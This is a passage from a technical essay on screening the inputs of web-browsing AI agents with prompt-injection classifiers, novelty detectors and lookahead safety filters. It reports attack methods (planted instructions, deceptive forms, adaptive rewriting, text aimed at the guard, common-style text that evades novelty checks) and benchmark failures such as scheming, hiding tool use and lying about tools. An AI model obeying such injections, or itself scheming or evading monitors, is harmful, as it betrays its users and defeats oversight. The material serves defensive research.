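| Without the list of checks | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Without the rest of the page as context | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Without extracting segments first | 62.3% | 39.5% |

Extraction and the comparison with the rest of the page both matter a great deal. Shortening the page mainly saves money and time. Without shortening, the system processed 11 times as much text and took 6.3 times as long, with almost the same miss rate.

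The main reason for caution is that the eight segment types correspond closely to the five attacks in the test. Some of the patterns are also specific to the page code of Reddit and GitLab, so they might not find the comments on the developer's forum. WebSentinel's list also has no entry for ordinary paragraphs, which were the most common place for an injection in BrowseSafe++ (11,105 of the 38,675 attacked pages).

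### Results on familiar and unfamiliar pages

The table lists the main error rates. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The miss rates for BrowseSafe-Guard and the 8% false alarm rate for WebAgentGuard are calculated from published accuracy and precision figures.

| Detector | Test pages | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and images with eight kinds of attack | 34% | 9% |
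| BrowseSafe-Guard, reading HTML | Held-out pages from BrowseSafe++ | 2% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, reading Markdown | The same pages | 6% | 7.4% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | Synthetic pages like its training data | 1.6% | 0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | Popular real sites with pop-up attacks | 10% | 8% |
| WebSentinel | Five published attacks and matching clean pages | 0% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 1.4% |

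WebAgentGuard's two rows show that results can change with the test pages. The larger guard raised no false alarms in 500 tries on synthetic pages, but flagged about one clean page in 12 on popular real sites. GPT-4.1, which had no special training for this task, caught only half the attacks on the synthetic pages but 80% on the real sites, with no false alarms.

BrowseSafe-Guard's low error rates were measured on pages collected through the same process as its training data, and its predecessor did much worse on data from elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues ran the earlier BrowseSafe classifier on their five attacks, it missed 7% of instructions planted in comments and issues, but 74% of deceptive forms and 89% of invisible pixel changes. The classifier had learned to recognise instructions, which deceptive forms and pixel changes don't need to contain.

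Small general-purpose detectors can be even less predictable. In *WebAgentGuard*'s tests on synthetic pages, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 93% of attacks but also flagged about 81% of clean pages. The second version flagged about 1% of clean pages but caught under 3% of attacks. In the same paper, the second version caught 93% of attacks on another benchmark and none on a third.

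Agents also read output from software tools, such as a confirmation that a password has changed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on harmless output of this kind. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. On a second benchmark, whose tools return structured data, it flagged 66.9%. Other detectors flagged almost nothing on either benchmark. A company that tests its detector only on web pages and emails could therefore miss a high rate of false positives on tool outputs.

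In 24.4% of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection shares no language with its page. Usually, the injection is an English instruction on a page in another language. A classifier could learn to treat this mismatch as a warning sign, which would help it catch these attacks but not those translated into the page's language.

### Attackers who adapt, and delay

Fixed test pages also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In BrowseSafe++, the original injections succeeded against seven unscreened agents on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise the original injection using feedback from the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Those runs measured how well agents resist injections, not how often a classifier misses them.

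Classifiers have done better against adaptive attacks in the papers that introduced them. Wang and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its text for up to 20 steps against WebSentinel. The miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2%, and the attacker's success against the agent fell from 64% to 6%. According to the researchers, text harmless enough to pass the checks is also less able to steer the agent. This is encouraging, but it comes from one method with a small budget, tested on 144 pages.

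*WebAgentGuard* reports a test in which the page contained text aimed at the guard. This text made detection easier in most cases, because an instruction to the guard is itself suspicious. The catch rate fell in one of the eight combinations of guard, benchmark and position, from 93.7% to 90.2%. In the failures the paper examines, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its written analysis, but then lost track of it and classified the page as harmless.

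Zhao and colleagues tested whole agents in more realistic conditions, with live email, chat, files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without extra defences, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks through group chat succeeded every time with all five models, partly because the agent software gave strangers' messages the same label as the user's own. Adding the pattern filter and a layer that reviews actions cut the success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. The researchers wrote seven rules for the sensitive resources in this benchmark and measured both layers together, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. It probably contributed little against malicious repositories, because the attack there is in code that runs on installation, not in text.

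Developers' safety reports can also make it hard to tell how much of an agent's resistance to attacks comes from screening. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers adaptive attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents, as well as attacks from a private benchmark that grew out of a public contest with 1.8 million submissions. A model trained to resist injections may do well in such tests without any screening. To measure a classifier's contribution, a developer has to run the same attacks with and without it.

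Screening also takes time. SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per screenshot, mostly to extract text, while GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds. WebAgentGuard takes 2.15 seconds in its smaller version and 3.24 in its larger one. The published design avoids adding this delay by running the guard while the agent chooses its action, which takes 5.4 to 7.7 seconds. But the agent has then already read the page, so the guard, like Chrome's parallel classifier, can stop only the actions that follow. If the agent had to wait for the larger guard's result before reading each page, 200 pages would add about 11 minutes to a task.

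Small models cost less to run. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general-purpose models.

### What a 1% error rate means over 200 pages

Suppose the developer's agent reads 200 pages per task, and 1 page in 1,000 is manipulative. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99% of manipulative pages and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. This performance is better than most of the results above.

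In 1,000 pages there is one manipulative page, which the classifier will almost certainly catch, and 999 harmless ones, of which it will flag about ten. So only about one alarm in 11 is real. In symbols, if p is the share of manipulative pages, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f],

which comes to 9%. The chance that a task of n pages has at least one false alarm is 1 − [1 − (1 − p)f]ⁿ, or 87%. The expected number of missed pages per task is npm, or 0.002, so about 1 task in 500 has a miss.

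Suppose a second agent reads forum threads and follows links that strangers post, so that 1 page in 50 is manipulative. It uses the same classifier with the same error rates.

| | 1 page in 1,000 manipulative | 1 page in 50 manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative pages per task | 0.2 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 67% |
| Tasks with at least one false alarm | 87% | 86% |
| Tasks with at least one miss | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 25 |

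The second agent encounters 20 times as many pages that the classifier misses, only because of which pages it visits. A company therefore can't judge how safe its agent is from a classifier's error rates unless it also knows the agent's induced input distribution. Changing where the agent looks, for example by making it try official documentation first, may reduce misses more than a better classifier would.

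The two agents should arguably use different thresholds as well. Suppose a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm. An agent should then flag a page when its score is more than (1 − p)/(pC) times as likely to come from a manipulative page as from a harmless one. If C is 1,000, this ratio is about 1 for the first agent and about 0.05 for the second, so the second should flag pages on much weaker evidence. Nobody knows p exactly, and it can change during a task when the agent follows a link from a manual to a forum.

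The same arithmetic explains why a classifier can score much better on a benchmark than in daily use. BrowseSafe-Guard has an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 on HTML pages. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Half the pages in that test contain an attack. If only 1 page in 1,000 did, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 13. To keep false alarms to 1 task in 20, a classifier for the agent that reads 200 pages per task could flag only about 1 harmless page in 3,900.

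Chen and colleagues' own data collection shows how rare true alarms can be in practice. They started with almost 1.1 million distinct pages that either a deployed classifier or a set of simple text patterns had flagged. Three leading models then voted on each page and judged that only 5.3% contained an injection. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages before the researchers removed duplicates. Even if it had flagged every confirmed injection, only about a tenth of its flags would have been right. The collection can't show how many injections both detectors missed.

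The worked example treats errors on different pages as independent, which is too simple. A detector that mistakes one tool's output format for an attack will flag it every time, so false alarms concentrate in the tasks that use that tool. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore counts stopped tasks directly. Two detectors that flagged about 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo would have stopped 69% and 60% of its tasks, while one that flagged 0.9% would have stopped 3%. Misses cluster too, since an attacker who finds wording the detector misses can post it on many pages.

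### Commands and persuasion

These benchmarks almost exclusively measure the detection of commands. BrowseSafe++ included a production page only if it contained an instruction that tries to redirect the agent from its task. By the researchers' labels, 37,095 of the 38,675 injections are explicit, 1,182 are indirect and 398 are stealthy. Only 14 rely mainly on emotional manipulation, and 65 try to distort rankings or reviews.

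Commands are a reasonable place to start because they have a recognisable form. Few legitimate pages contain commands telling an AI agent to forward someone's email. Some do, such as security tutorials with sample attacks, but they are rare enough that a classifier can still learn the pattern.

The vendor's page that steers the developer's agent towards a paid product is much harder for a classifier to catch. It contains no instructions to an AI agent. WebSentinel can catch some attacks that contain no explicit instructions, but it does so by finding parts of a page that don't belong there, and a sales pitch is normal on a vendor's site.

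Some forms of manipulation without commands are harder to detect than others. *Role-setting*, which tells the agent that it now has a different identity and duties, is close to a command and has few honest uses on a page for human readers. It is also common; role manipulation is the largest category in BrowseSafe++, with 9,672 pages. *Flattery* can also be recognized by its wording, but polite replies and ordinary advertising use similar wording, so a classifier that flagged it would block many harmless pages.

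*False evidence* may leave no trace on the page. Suppose the vendor writes that the free library has a serious security flaw. This claim may be very useful to the agent if it is true, but it is manipulation if it is false. The words are the same in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the page must give both the same score and will be wrong about one of them. There are related formal proofs that certain filters cannot exist.

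A *one-sided argument* is difficult to classify because every sentence in it may be true. The vendor could describe three real failures of the free library and leave out that its maintainers fixed them last year. The classifier would need to have read other pages to notice the omission. Legitimate advocacy, such as a lawyer's brief, a product review or a maintainer's case for upgrading, also leaves things out, and an agent that could read none of it would be of little use.

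More information would help with part of this. A classifier given the developer's request for a diagnosis can detect that the page is mostly selling something. One with search access could check public vulnerability lists for the alleged flaw. It could also attach a note that the page comes from a competitor of the library and gives no evidence, which would do much less harm than blocking the page if its claim turns out to be true. But each of these steps moves from classifying a page towards investigating its claims. The developer's agent would have to read another page, the library's own bug tracker, to check the vendor's claim.

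## Detecting inputs unlike those the agent was trained on

A content classifier would probably pass the crash record from the company's test machine, because it contains no attempt to influence the reader. The agent may still misread the record, since the engineers invented its format. A *novelty check* addresses this by measuring how far an input is from the agent's training data. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it could also catch kinds of manipulation that no classifier has learned to detect, but the measured results fall well short of this.

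Before measuring how unfamiliar an input is, a developer has to decide what counts as familiar. A large language model's training data covers so much of the public web that few pages are entirely new to it. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) therefore compares inputs with a chosen reference set, whether or not similar text appeared in the model's original training data. For the developer's agent, this set might be a few thousand harmless pages from earlier debugging tasks.

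### Likelihood, distance and disagreement

One kind of score comes from a generative model that learns to predict the reference data. For text, the usual measure is *perplexity*. If the model gives the n tokens (words or word fragments) of a page the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 15 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. A high value suggests unfamiliar text, but the averaging can hide a short anomaly. Replacing 20 tokens of a 1,000-token page with a string whose own perplexity is 10,000 would raise the page's perplexity from 15 to only about 17. *AP-OOD* (2026) instead uses information from individual tokens, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. It also notes that many older novelty detectors assume a model that sorts inputs into classes, which an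 ordinary language model doesn't do.

Another approach runs the input through a neural network and measures distance in the network's *feature space*. The network turns the input into a list of numbers z. If the reference inputs have the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

D(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

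Take just two features: how much code a page contains (a) and how many numbers (b). Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that their correlation is 0.8, because pages with more code usually have more numbers. The formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

A long programming tutorial with a = 2 and b = 2 gets a distance of 2.1, while the crash record, with a = −2 and b = 2, gets 6.3. Both are equally far from the average in a straight line, but the crash record scores higher because the reference set contains many pages with a lot of code and numbers, and very few with a lot of numbers and almost no code.

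An *ensemble* is a group of models that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones. If five classifiers all give a forum thread a 2% to 4% chance of being manipulative, but give the crash record anything from 5% to 90%, the wide spread suggests that the crash record is unlike their training data. This method can miss an unfamiliar input if all the models make the same mistake on it.

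### Setting a threshold

Developers usually flag an input when its novelty score exceeds a threshold set at a quantile of the scores of harmless data, as in SnapGuard. This limits false alarms but leaves the miss rate unknown. With 1,000 harmless pages and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. The detector must not have been trained on these pages, because models tend to give lower novelty scores to their training examples than to new examples of the same kind.

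*Conformal prediction* adds a guarantee for finite samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to detecting outliers. For a calibration set of n harmless pages, the *conformal p-value* of a new page is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1).

The check flags the page if p(x) ≤ α. Suppose n is 999 and α is 1%. If the new page comes from the same source as the calibration pages, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The page therefore has a 10 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top ten and raising a false alarm, whatever score the check uses, even one that cannot detect unfamiliar pages.

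The 1% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a company normally has just one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that p-values from a shared calibration set depend on one another, so an unlucky set affects every page screened with it. With 999 independent calibration pages, the actual false alarm rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also derive a bound on the false alarm rate that accounts for this variation.

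### How an agent breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration pages and the new page would be equally probable in any order. An agent that picks its own pages violates this. Suppose 1% of the calibration pages were raw machine logs and had the highest scores, so the threshold flags all logs and nothing else. When the agent diagnoses the developer's crash, a quarter of the pages it opens are logs. The detector's false alarm rate rises from 1% to 25%, although only the agent's choice of pages has changed.

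Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, warn that merely letting a model select its next data point can cause distribution shifts, which may build up over time until standard methods fail entirely. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes one round of this process, in which the training data determine the distribution of the next inputs. Prinster and colleagues extend it to many rounds, where each new input can depend on everything before it, as the next page an agent opens does.

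Statisticians have several partial repairs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration point by the ratio w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how much more common such inputs are now than during calibration. In the example, logs would get a weight of 25 and all other pages about 0.76. But this requires knowing the ratios or estimating them from many of the new inputs, and no weighting helps with a kind of page absent from the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weights that can favour recent data, which reduces the loss of coverage when inputs drift.

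Prinster and colleagues prove that a valid procedure exists for any joint distribution with a density. The general version requires knowing that density, and its running time grows with the factorial of the number of data points. They also derive practical versions for systems whose selection rule is known. The guarantee held for these versions in simulated protein design and active learning tasks where leading alternatives failed. A web agent is a harder case because its next page depends on the model's choice and on what other people have published.

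A company could instead calibrate on whole runs. It would record the highest novelty score in each of 999 harmless runs and compare a new run's highest score with those. The pages within a run still depend on one another, but the runs are exchangeable if the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same. This limits the share of harmless runs that the check interrupts. However, the threshold must be higher because each run has perhaps 200 chances to produce an extreme score, and a higher threshold misses more of the unfamiliar inputs. The limit also no longer holds once developers retrain the agent, and recalibrating on its recent runs can let the threshold drift.

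### When unfamiliar data score as familiar

No threshold helps if the score ranks inputs in the wrong order. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this happens with images. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

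| Glow's training data | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Two other types of generative model did the same. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this failure as especially common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

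A biased coin helps to explain this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. Typical sequences have about 60 heads, though each one is less probable than 100 heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that generative models behave similarly. They propose testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, which can flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. The test solved several of the difficult image cases, but not all.

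Distance scores can also rank inputs backwards. Saghir used nine features to summarise how a small language model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, then measured a Mahalanobis-type distance from harmless reference texts. On hateful tweets, the distance score had an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) of only 0.444. Chance is 0.5, so the score tended to rank hateful text as more familiar than harmless text. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644, so the features held useful information that the distance score did not capture.

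Saghir attributes the reversal to how tightly the texts cluster. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. If harmless texts have a squared centre distance of 0 and a spread of 2, their average is 2. If hateful texts have a squared centre distance of 1 and a spread of 0.5, their average is 1.5, so they look more familiar even though their centre is farther away. Saghir found the same combination in toxic chats, but the score worked reasonably well on spam. The reversals are modest and come from small models, so they show that a distance score needs testing on each kind of danger, not that it always fails.

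A detector can also appear to work because of an irrelevant difference, such as text length. The performance of another score that Saghir tested on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only texts of similar length. A developer who tested that score on short forum posts and long crash records might think it detected novelty when it mostly measured length.

### What familiar data can teach

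Could a better detector avoid these failures? In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that trains only on familiar data and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call the problem learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest its set of possible rules allows as the training sample grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions within a stated range.

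The problem isn't learnable if the detector must handle every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of page is equally common among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best rule admits that kind if 1% of incoming pages are unfamiliar, but flags it if 99% are. The training data contain only familiar pages, so they can't be used to estimate that percentage.

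Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail under mild conditions even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result and disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and the data can't show whether a gap contains familiar inputs that haven't come up yet or unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, a ranking measure also called AUROC, so a developer can't avoid them by postponing the choice of threshold.

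Both groups also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions, for example if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The learner can then admit an input only if it is within τ of a training example. This rule never admits an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this sort. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

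Manipulative pages don't have to differ much from the pages the agent was trained on. In Chen and colleagues' matched pairs, the attacked page and its harmless control differ only by the injection. An attacker can make the difference even smaller by copying a familiar page and changing one link.

### A test on language models

Off-the-shelf safety models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that researchers struggle to find new ones to test them on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own *guard model*, which rates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. They trained it on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven. The model's original training probably included some related material, but they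 argue that models learn what counts as safe mainly in the later stages of training, which they controlled.

They added novelty scores to the guard's own score:

S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_novelty.

They picked the largest λ that didn't reduce the guard's catch rate on familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar data influenced the choice. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

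| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
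| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with the familiar unsafe conversations included, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the seven unfamiliar sets alone. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because its members' scores were highly correlated.

The gain from the detectors looks large compared with the effect of model size. In another model family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detectors averaged 36.0%. But raising the allowed false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations from 1% to 2% lifted the 9-billion-parameter guard's average to 44.1% without a novelty detector, which makes the gain from the detectors look smaller.

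Perplexity helped catch flattery, where many words in the reply are unusual, but did little for lies about tools, where averaging dilutes the few words that are out of place. The Mahalanobis score brought the largest relative gains on tool use and insecure code, whose representations lay farthest from those of familiar conversations, but catch rates for both stayed below 10%.

This experiment tests monitoring more than input screening, because the detectors scored whole conversations, including the assistant's replies. For scheming, flattery and control, the prompts were ordinary and only the reply was unusual, so a check that runs before the model reads its input would have found nothing unusual. The jailbreak result is the most relevant to input screening.

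### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

Refusing inputs that score as unfamiliar would make sense if unfamiliar inputs were dangerous and familiar ones safe. The official documentation for the developer's library fits that assumption because it is both familiar and safe, so a novelty check would rightly admit it.

The vendor's sales page is dangerous, but its style is among the most common on the web, so a novelty check is unlikely to stop it. Saghir's measurements on hateful tweets show the same problem. Anyone trying to get past a novelty check also has a strong reason to write in a common style.

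The false alarms come from inputs that are unfamiliar but safe. Feng and colleagues had 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. An agent that stopped whenever the Mahalanobis detector flagged an input would therefore stop at nearly every harmless page in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's reference data cut its false alarms to 7.6% without lowering its average catch rate. Developers can thus fix such errors with a few examples, but only after somebody has noticed them and confirmed that the inputs are harmless.

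A site redesign could cause similar alarms, because it changes how information looks without changing its content. Researchers may know little about how agents themselves cope with such changes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that none of the studies they selected had tested a change in how the environment appears to the agent.

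Jailbreaks are the best evidence that some inputs are both unfamiliar and dangerous, and that a novelty score can help detect them. The combined detector still missed 30% of the jailbreaks.

The crash record doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because whether it is dangerous depends on how well this particular agent reads it. A high novelty score is therefore better evidence that the agent's past test results no longer apply than that a page is hostile. The content classifier's low score on an unfamiliar page also deserves less trust. These doubts are a reason to refer the page to an overseer or admit it with a warning, since refusing the crash record outright would have deprived the developer of her best evidence.

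### Reading activations before the agent does

The most informative novelty scores come from *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input, but their usefulness depends on which model they come from. In Feng and colleagues' test, distances computed from the guard's activations raised the average catch rate from 38.8% to 44.8%, while those from the original model, before its safety training, raised it only to 39.4%. The agent's own activations might be even better for detecting inputs unlike those it was trained on.

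A model produces activations for a page only by processing it. A detector that reads the agent's activations can therefore stop the next action, as Chrome's parallel classifier does, but it can't stop the agent from processing the page. *TrajAD* (2026) looks for anomalies in agents' runs, so it works even later, after the agent has acted. It does transfer well to new kinds of task. A version trained without examples from embodied AI, where agents act in physical or simulated surroundings, detected anomalies there almost as well as one trained with them (F1 scores of 83.09% and 83.84%), though it was worse at locating the faulty step. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, check earlier by scoring a simulated robot's planned actions, which requires predicting where those actions lead.

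Activations can be used for screening if a separate copy of the model reads each page before the agent does. Software computes a novelty score from the copy's activations, and the agent receives the page only if the score is low enough. A hostile page may affect the copy, but the copy has no tools, writes no text for the agent and keeps no memory of the page. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector already uses the activations of a separate guard model, so a developer could run it on pages before an agent receives them, although their experiment did not measure how well it would work for this purpose.

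A copy as large as the agent roughly doubles the computation needed to read each page. A smaller model needs less, but a page that is unusual for it may be ordinary for the agent, or vice versa. The copy also needs the agent's history to reproduce its activations, because a page of Swahili grammar is ordinary in a translation task but odd in the middle of a debugging session. Processing that history takes more computation and lets any manipulative text the agent has already read influence the check on the next page.

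## Predicting where an action will lead before taking it

A page can be honest, familiar and safe to read, and still lead the agent to a bad outcome. Suppose someone in the developer's forum thread recommends a clean install, which means deleting the library and every saved copy of it, then reinstalling it. This is usually good advice, but her project needs an old version that the official site no longer offers, and the only other copy is in the stranger's repository. Once the agent deletes the saved copies, it has to either run unvetted code or leave her without a working library.

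A *lookahead check* predicts what an action will lead to, including the inputs it will bring in later, and judges the prediction before the agent acts. It has four parts. A *forward model* predicts the state that would follow an action, such as which page would load or which files would remain. A measure of danger scores the predicted states. A limit sets how much danger is acceptable, and a fallback replaces any action whose predicted danger exceeds it. The fallback might be to make a backup, go back a page or ask a person for help.

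### Risk values and the step with no way back

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, a method for training robots safely, measure danger as the expected discounted chance that the agent later enters an unsafe state. Let cₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it isn't, and let the run end when the agent enters an unsafe state. The *risk value* of action aₜ in state sₜ is then

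Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

E is the average over what may happen next if the agent keeps acting as usual. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant dangers count for less. If γ is 1, the risk value is the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state.

For the clean install, a state is unsafe if the agent has run the stranger's code or has given up and left the project without its library. Suppose γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.3, and an agent that reads the thread follows the advice a quarter of the time and otherwise does something harmless. After the deletion, both remaining options lead straight to an unsafe state, so each has a risk value of 0.9. The deletion comes one step earlier, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Opening the thread has a value of 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.18.

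| Step | Is the next state unsafe? | Risk value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the forum thread | No | 0.18 | Allow |
| 2. Delete the library and its saved copies | No | 0.81 | Block |
| 3. Install from the stranger's repository | Yes | 0.90 | Block, but giving up also scores 0.90 |

A check that looked only one step ahead would not stop the agent until step 3, when no safe option is left. A check that uses the risk value stops the agent at step 2, when it can still copy the old version somewhere else. But with the discount γ at 0.5, the deletion would score only 0.25 and the check would allow it.

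### Safety filters

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action which breaks no rule now can still put a system in a state where it can't avoid a later catastrophe. For example, a car speeding towards a wall may be unable to avoid a crash some time before it hits. Engineers use a *safety filter*, which detects proposed actions that would lead to such a state and changes them.

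Many filters measure danger by a margin ℓ(s), the distance between a state and failure, which is negative once the system has failed. For a car, ℓ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define the safety value of a starting state as

V(s₀) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)].

V is the smallest margin the system would reach if it did everything it could to stay safe. If V is negative, no way of acting can prevent failure. V assumes the best possible behaviour from now on, while the risk value assumes the agent's usual behaviour. Opening the forum thread carries some risk because this agent sometimes follows bad advice, but V would still be positive, since a careful agent could read the thread and ignore the advice. A filter based on V therefore interferes as little as possible, but it depends heavily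 on having a fallback as careful as V assumes.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on a prepared backup, such as braking to a stop. In one of them, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup, and allows the action only if the backup would still work. If the developer's backup plan is to restore the saved version of the library, the filter blocks the agent from deleting that version. The forward model has to simulate only one planned response, which is easier than predicting everything the agent might do.

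### Learning risk from past failures

Engineers can write equations for how a car moves, but not for everything a robot's camera might show, so Recovery RL learns the risk value from experience. Training starts with recorded actions that include failures, such as steering into an obstacle. A neural network called a *safety critic* learns to estimate Q from these records, so it can score an action without simulating the states that follow. One policy performs the task, and a separate *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce risk, takes over whenever the critic's estimate exceeds the limit.

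Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other methods in six simulated settings, including mazes and a task in which a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the rest. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method, and about three times better on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. It normally learned the block task from 20,000 recorded transitions, but it also performed well with 1,000.

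In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor in such cases. A bigger obstacle for web agents is that the method needs recorded failures. A laboratory can safely let a simulated arm knock over blocks thousands of times, but few companies have thousands of records of agents destroying the only copy of something.

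### Staying where the predictions hold

A forward model is trained, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar states. An agent that plans with it may prefer a course of action because the model wrongly predicts a good result. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) guard against this while training an agent on a fixed set of past records. They learn a forward model, then divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if they can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution of next states is within a distance α of the true one. In the simulated world where the agent trains, any unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a large penalty.

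This makes the simulation pessimistic, so a policy that does well in it should do nearly as well in reality. If rewards lie between −R and R, and the starting conditions are known, the real total is at least

(total in the pessimistic simulation) − 2γRα / (1 − γ)².

If R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, totals can't exceed 10 and the deduction is 1.8, so a policy that scores 8 in the simulation will earn at least 6.2 in reality. With γ at 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, totals can't exceed 100 but the deduction is 198, so the theorem's guarantee is almost useless.

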